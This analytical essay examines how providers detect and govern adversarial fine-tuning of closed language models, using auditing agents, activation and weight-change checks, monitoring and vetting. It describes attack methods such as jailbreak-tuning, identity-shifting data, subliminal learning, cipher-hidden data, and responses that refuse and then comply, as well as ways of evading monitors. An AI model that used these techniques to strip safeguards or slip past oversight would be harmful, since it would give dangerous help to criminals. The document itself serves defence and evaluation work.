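A fixed test can't include a prompt the provider doesn't know about. In October 2025, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* proposed using an AI agent that designs its own tests. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, can read training examples, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a set of harmful requests on either version. It can add a system prompt or trigger from the training file to those requests, or write them in a cipher. It can also run code and ask for a summary of the whole file. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider decides which scores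 raise an alarm.

The researchers tested eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models, with 20 audits of each model for every set of tools. The table shows the share of audits that detected an attack, at two false-alarm rates:

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
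| Training data, both models and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The fixed set of requests, which most resembles an ordinary post-training evaluation, missed about four-fifths of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Detection improved most when the agent could adapt the requests to the training data.

The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on one audit of a harmless model. There were only 100 such audits, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. Setting the limit high enough to avoid it would have cut detections from about 90 to 10 out of 160. The harmless audits also covered just five models, too few to represent a provider's customers. The set of tools without code or summaries detected slightly fewer attacks, but its result depended much less on one audit.

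Even with all the tools, the agent missed the attack in 70 of the 160 attack audits, though it detected every type of attack at least once. It did worst on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up bad behaviour from number sequences written by a badly behaved model. Nothing in such a file looks harmful, and the tuned model did no worse than the original on the fixed requests. The agent also had trouble with a cipher that hides words at the ends of lines of verse. It could find a few adversarial examples in a large, otherwise harmless file only after getting a summary of the whole file.

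The eight attacks included identity-shifting data, alone and hidden among ordinary examples. In a published audit, the agent read the file, recognised the persona, compared the results with and without its system prompt, and scored the job 9. The researchers did not test borderline data or the published form of jailbreak-tuning.

Some false alarms were arguably correct. The agent found that a model trained on Alpaca would answer a harmful request in a simple cipher, although the original model had refused it. The study counts this model as harmless because nobody meant to damage it, but a provider would still want to know about this behavior.

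False alarms would outnumber real attacks if attacks were rare. If one job in every 1,000 were an attack, then at the rates reported for all the tools, only about one alarm in 19 would be genuine. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate a customer's job but weak grounds for closing the account.

An audit using only the training data and the two models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average training job cost $120. When another agent reviewed ten such audits and investigated further, detection rose from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false alarms. A newer model would probably do better. An attacker could write training examples meant to mislead the auditor. The researchers tried to distract it and failed, but they think a more skilled attacker might succeed.

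### Detection from activations

An auditing agent has to provoke harmful behaviour in order to see it. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, describes a method that looks for signs of harmful training inside the model and needs no answers from it. The provider gives the original and tuned models the same 10 to 30 prompts and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, then removes the features that mostly reflect writing style. The score for a prompt *x* is the squared size of what remains:

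$$S(x)=\lVert \Delta \hat h(x)\rVert^2$$

The provider averages the scores and raises an alarm if the result is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tuned models. Parekh puts the false-alarm rate at this threshold below 2.5%.

Parekh tested the method on models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, using harmful medical advice mixed with good advice. On the smallest model, the method detected every contaminated version, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A comparison method that examined the models' answers detected none of them when fewer than 7.5% of the examples were harmful.

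The gap in scores between clean and contaminated models grew only from 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful data to 3.67 with 20%. If the score measured how much the harmful examples had changed the model, the gap should have grown much more. The method may be detecting some other difference between the two groups of models.

It also did worse in two cases. Parekh reports the AUROC, the chance that a contaminated model scores higher than a clean one (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUROC fell to about 0.82 for SmolLM2, whose clean versions varied much more, and to between 0.82 and 0.86 when the smallest model was trained with low-rank adaptation, which limits how much the weights change. Parekh argues that an attacker who used low-rank adaptation would also do less harm, but Yoon and colleagues found the opposite with identity-shifting data on Llama-3.1-8B. Microsoft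 trains its customers' models with low-rank adaptation, so this weakness would affect ordinary jobs.

Parekh did not test identity-shifting data. A harmless legal persona produced an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level and good for avoiding false alarms. However, the method might also miss identity-shifting data, because that data combines a persona with harmless tasks.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (October 2026) scores a fine-tuned model by comparing its weight changes with those from known harmful, safety and ordinary training. On four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score ranked training mixtures almost perfectly by their share of harmful data. It remained informative with low-rank adaptation and tended to rise with the attack success rate. However, the harmful reference models were trained on openly harmful answers, so the score may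 be less useful for training data that contains none.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) instead looks for tasks on which training has planted biased content. It compares next-token probabilities from the original and tuned models to find the tasks that changed most, then searches the tuned model's answers for recurring content. Using activations did not locate the affected tasks any better, so a provider should compare outputs before adding more complicated internal checks.

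### A testing order for an assessor

1. Read the training file and list its system prompts, repeated phrases and unexplained strings. Any of these could be needed to bring out the harmful behaviour, and a test that leaves it out may show nothing.
2. Test the original model with every prompt planned for the tuned one. If the customer started from an already fine-tuned model, use the provider's original release, because earlier training may have done part of the damage.
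3. Put plain harmful requests to every copy the customer could use, and report each subject separately. This is the cheapest test of behaviour, and a model that fails it needs no further testing.
4. Repeat the requests with the start of an answer supplied, and then with the prompts and strings from the training file. A much larger rise than in the original model suggests that training has weakened refusals that still look intact.
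5. Add requests and repeat the runs at several temperatures, especially if a score is close to the pass mark. Check how often the customer has submitted similar files, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.
6. Run an auditing agent on models that have passed so far. It can try ciphers and combinations of prompts that a fixed test leaves out. A person should review its evidence before the provider rejects the job, since most alarms may be false.
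7. Use activations or weight changes last, and calibrate the check on clean jobs trained the same way. An unusual score is a reason to test more requests, but a normal score shouldn't overrule a failed test of the model's answers.

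## Deciding whether to offer fine-tuning, and to whom

Even a provider that runs every available check will probably release some damaged models, so it has to decide whether the service is worth the risk. OpenAI is about to stop selling fine-tuning, while Microsoft plans to keep it for existing customers until at least April 2027.

### Which services remain in December 2026

OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers were to have access until 6 January 2027, but Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that OpenAI has moved the cutoff to 15 December 2026.

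OpenAI also plans to retire fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models on 23 October 2026. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions follow on 14 January 2027, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) quotes an OpenAI notice that puts their fine-tuned versions on the same schedule. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about a month to use the resulting model.

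OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses require fine-tuning. Only a year earlier, it had recommended fine-tuning to businesses and compared it to having a suit tailored. One customer guessed in a forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, that the company wanted to save money.

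Neither the quoted parts of the email nor the closure notice mentions safety. The short notice OpenAI gave before retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is weak evidence that safety motivated their retirement, and even weaker evidence that it motivated the closure of fine-tuning. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a widely available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. It gave three months for these models and no reason for the short notice.

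Other companies still sell fine-tuning of closed models, or did when these sources last described their services. The table draws on guides from Microsoft and, for Google and Amazon, on a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI:

| Provider | Closed models | Who can train them | Information from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 | June 2026 |
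| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Customers in a private preview | May 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite | Customers of its Vertex AI service | Late 2025 |
| Amazon | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Customers of its Bedrock service | Late 2025 |

Under Microsoft's schedule, new customers lost the ability to fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in October 2026, and existing customers can run their fine-tuned versions until October 2027. Researchers repeatedly attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, so their results will stay relevant after OpenAI's service closes, although Microsoft's checks may catch different things.

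Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google and Amazon still offered fine-tuning, but Google's position may have changed since. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash through the Gemini API go to newer models from 1 December. The Gemini API is a different service from Vertex AI, so an assessor would have to ask Google which models customers can still train.

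The companies also differ in what they disclose about safeguards. OpenAI and Microsoft describe checks on the training data and the finished model. For Google and Amazon, the Future of Life Institute records only that they have safety mitigations. In the 2025 jailbreak-tuning experiments, Amazon screened the training data and Google did not.

Microsoft also lets ordinary users train a model but requires an owner's role to deploy it. This gives a company some control over its own staff, but it doesn't stop an attacker who opened the account and therefore holds the owner's role.

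### The unguarded copy

Murphy and colleagues produced jailbreak-tuned models that answered nearly any harmful request. They argue that a company releasing any model that others can fine-tune, open-weight or closed, should assume it is also releasing the model's "evil twin", which has the same abilities and can be used for any purpose. They expect this to hold until someone develops safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

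If they are right, a provider has to base its decision on what the model could do for a criminal if it refused nothing, not on how often the original model refuses. The provider can tolerate the loss of refusals if such a model could give no serious help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. If the model could give that help, the provider shouldn't offer it for fine-tuning without some other protection that it has good reason to trust.

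A provider can test this itself, since it has the weights and can train a copy without safeguards for its own specialists to examine. The copy has to keep the original's abilities. Some attacks damage them badly, and testing a damaged copy would make the original look safer than it is. The specialists also have to check whether the answers are correct. Murphy and colleagues report that their models complied with requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but a model that complies may still give useless instructions.

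The argument overstates the danger in some cases. Identity-shifting data did not raise GPT-4o's attack success rate in early 2025, and when it worked on other models, it sometimes made them much less capable. This provides little reassurance to a provider, because an attacker can choose another method, and a different kind of harmless-looking data did work on GPT-4o.

### What the provider still controls

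Unlike an open-weight model, an unguarded copy of a closed model stays on the provider's computers. The provider can read the requests, block answers, delete the model and close the account. Kazdan and colleagues published two sample answers that suggest blocking can be uneven. Their fine-tuned GPT-4o explained how to hide income from the tax authorities, but when they asked about distributing pirated films, they got a moderation notice instead of instructions.

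This control is worth more against some crimes than others. Kazdan and colleagues expect a jailbroken frontier model to appeal to people running large scams or misinformation campaigns, which need many answers. Suppose a monitor notices each harmful exchange with a probability of only 20%, and its errors are independent. A campaign of 50 requests would escape notice with probability

$$(1-0.2)^{50} \approx 0.000014$$

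or about once in 70,000 campaigns. A single request would escape 80% of the time, and closing the account later would not take back the answer. The independence assumption flatters the monitor, since an attacker who finds a disguise that works once can use it every time. Even so, monitoring is a reasonable main defence against fraud and a poor one against a request where one good answer could lead to many deaths.

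### What customers gain

Microsoft says fine-tuning can give customers better results than prompting alone, let them train on more examples than would fit in a request, and save them money by shortening prompts. It also says smaller fine-tuned models can answer faster.

OpenAI's explanation for closing its service implies that these benefits have shrunk. In the article by Sawers, Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, argues that most developers now improve the prompts and tools around a model instead of training it, but that a few specialised companies are training models more than ever.

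Microsoft's figures are consistent with this. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reports that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models. The post is promotional, and its figures measure use of existing models rather than demand for new training. But Microsoft has since extended the training period for both models by about six months, which suggests that some customers still want new training.

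If a fine-tuning service has only a small group of heavy users, closing it would inconvenience few customers, though it might harm those few a great deal. Staff could also feasibly review a few hundred customers individually.

### Open-weight models and the size of the gap

The availability of open-weight models is probably the strongest argument for offering fine-tuning. Anyone can download one and train away its refusals, with no provider to inspect the data or read the answers. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of their most advanced models without safeguards against retraining. OpenAI and Google had released the weights of weaker models, also without such safeguards.

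Retraining an open-weight model used to require some expertise and hardware, but those barriers have fallen. For example, the cloud company Crusoe lets customers choose an open-weight model, upload their data, start training in a few clicks and download the finished weights (Help Net Security, *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*, 2026).

The argument works only if the open-weight model is about as capable as the closed one. An attacker who can already get equivalent help elsewhere gains little from a compromised closed model. If the closed model is well ahead, a copy with its safeguards removed may provide help that no open-weight model can, and a provider that allows fine-tuning adds to the danger.

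How much risk fine-tuning adds depends on how the model on offer, which may be far behind the provider's best, compares with open-weight models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer open-weight models have overtaken it, so letting customers fine-tune it in December 2026 adds much less risk than it did at release. The same argument wouldn't apply to a leading model that a company had just released.

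A provider should measure for itself how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, separately for each serious kind of harm, because two models with similar scores on general tests can differ greatly in their ability to find security flaws or plan laboratory work. Help Net Security describes open-weight models as catching up, but its article reports a product announcement by a company that profits from open-weight models.

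### Vetted customers, weaker models and monitoring

Vetting customers reduces the number of attackers who get access. OpenAI's staged closure has had a similar effect, since it left the service open only to customers with a history of using it. However, recent use is poor evidence of good intentions, and an attacker still using a compromised model would have counted as an active customer. To keep attackers out, a provider would need to know who the customer is and what the model is for.

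Outside fine-tuning, OpenAI already vets security specialists for Daybreak Blue, a programme announced in August 2026 that gives them a general model with safeguards adapted to authorised defensive work (Infobae, *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad*, 2026). OpenAI planned to end individuals' API access to the programme on 20 November. Their keys would still work, but the model would return to its usual refusals. Specialists who wanted to keep using the programme through the API would need a business account.

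The programme offers a useful alternative to fine-tuning for customers who need fewer refusals for legitimate work. The provider decides which refusals to relax and can restore them without retraining anything. Vetting can also have drawbacks for customers. Infobae reports that OpenAI decided to train its models on sessions from personal accounts in the programme, even if the user had opted out. One reason the company gave was better protection against misuse. Some specialists said they would leave, and OpenAI then promised a way to opt out.

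Vetting can't stop honest customers from accidentally weakening a model's refusals, and their users may then exploit the weakened model. Vetted customers' models therefore need the same safety tests as everyone else's.

**Offering only weaker models** limits what an attacker can gain, even from an attack nobody has discovered yet. In late 2025, Anthropic allowed fine-tuning only of Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, and OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 and o4-mini but not GPT-5. Google, by contrast, included Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time. Weaker models are no harder to compromise. Claude 3 Haiku answered most harmful requests after the attack by Kazdan and colleagues, so any protection came from its limited capabilities.

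This policy becomes less attractive to customers as newer models improve. If a new model with a good prompt does a job better than a fine-tuned old model, few customers will pay to train the old one. OpenAI gave much the same reason for closing its service.

**Monitoring use** lets a provider offer stronger models to more people, but it has to keep working for as long as anyone uses the models, including on answers designed to evade it. Researchers have built attacks whose individual exchanges look innocent, so a provider should check each answer and also look for patterns across an account.

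Which of these measures a provider needs depends on what the model could do without its safeguards. If it could do no more than existing open-weight models, monitoring and ordinary account checks are probably enough. If it could do somewhat more, the provider should limit access to vetted customers and watch them closely. If a single answer could seriously help someone commit mass violence, none of these measures is reliable enough, and the provider should offer an older model instead.

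### Disclosure and bug bounties

Providers also need a way to learn about attacks they have missed. Kazdan and colleagues found that a model could learn to open with a refusal and then answer anyway. They told OpenAI on 17 January 2025 and submitted a formal security report on 23 January. On 21 February, OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability and awarded them a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a security flaw. The researchers also told Anthropic, but they don't say when. Both companies confirmed that they understood the problem and gave permission to publish.

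This is a good example of disclosure, but the companies did not promise a fix in their statements. After earlier reports, OpenAI eventually blocked the harmful examples that had removed GPT-4's refusals in 2023, but its service still accepted identity-shifting data in 2026. Providers can fairly easily train a filter to recognise a particular harmful dataset, but stopping an attack that uses harmless-looking data may require changes to training or to the checks on answers. A provider should therefore repeat reported attacks whenever it adds a model or changes a safeguard, and pay for variants that defeat an earlier fix.

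A bounty also helps only if outsiders can afford to test the service and are allowed to. Training GPT-4o for this attack cost about $85, and Kazdan and colleagues limited themselves to about $100 of credit for attacking the model. Another team had to drop some test requests after OpenAI flagged its account. Free credits and registered test accounts would remove both obstacles at little cost to a provider.

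Independent testing will be harder once OpenAI stops accepting fine-tuning jobs. Researchers testing whether these attacks still work on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 will probably have to go through Microsoft, and under Microsoft's schedule, only existing customers can fine-tune those models.
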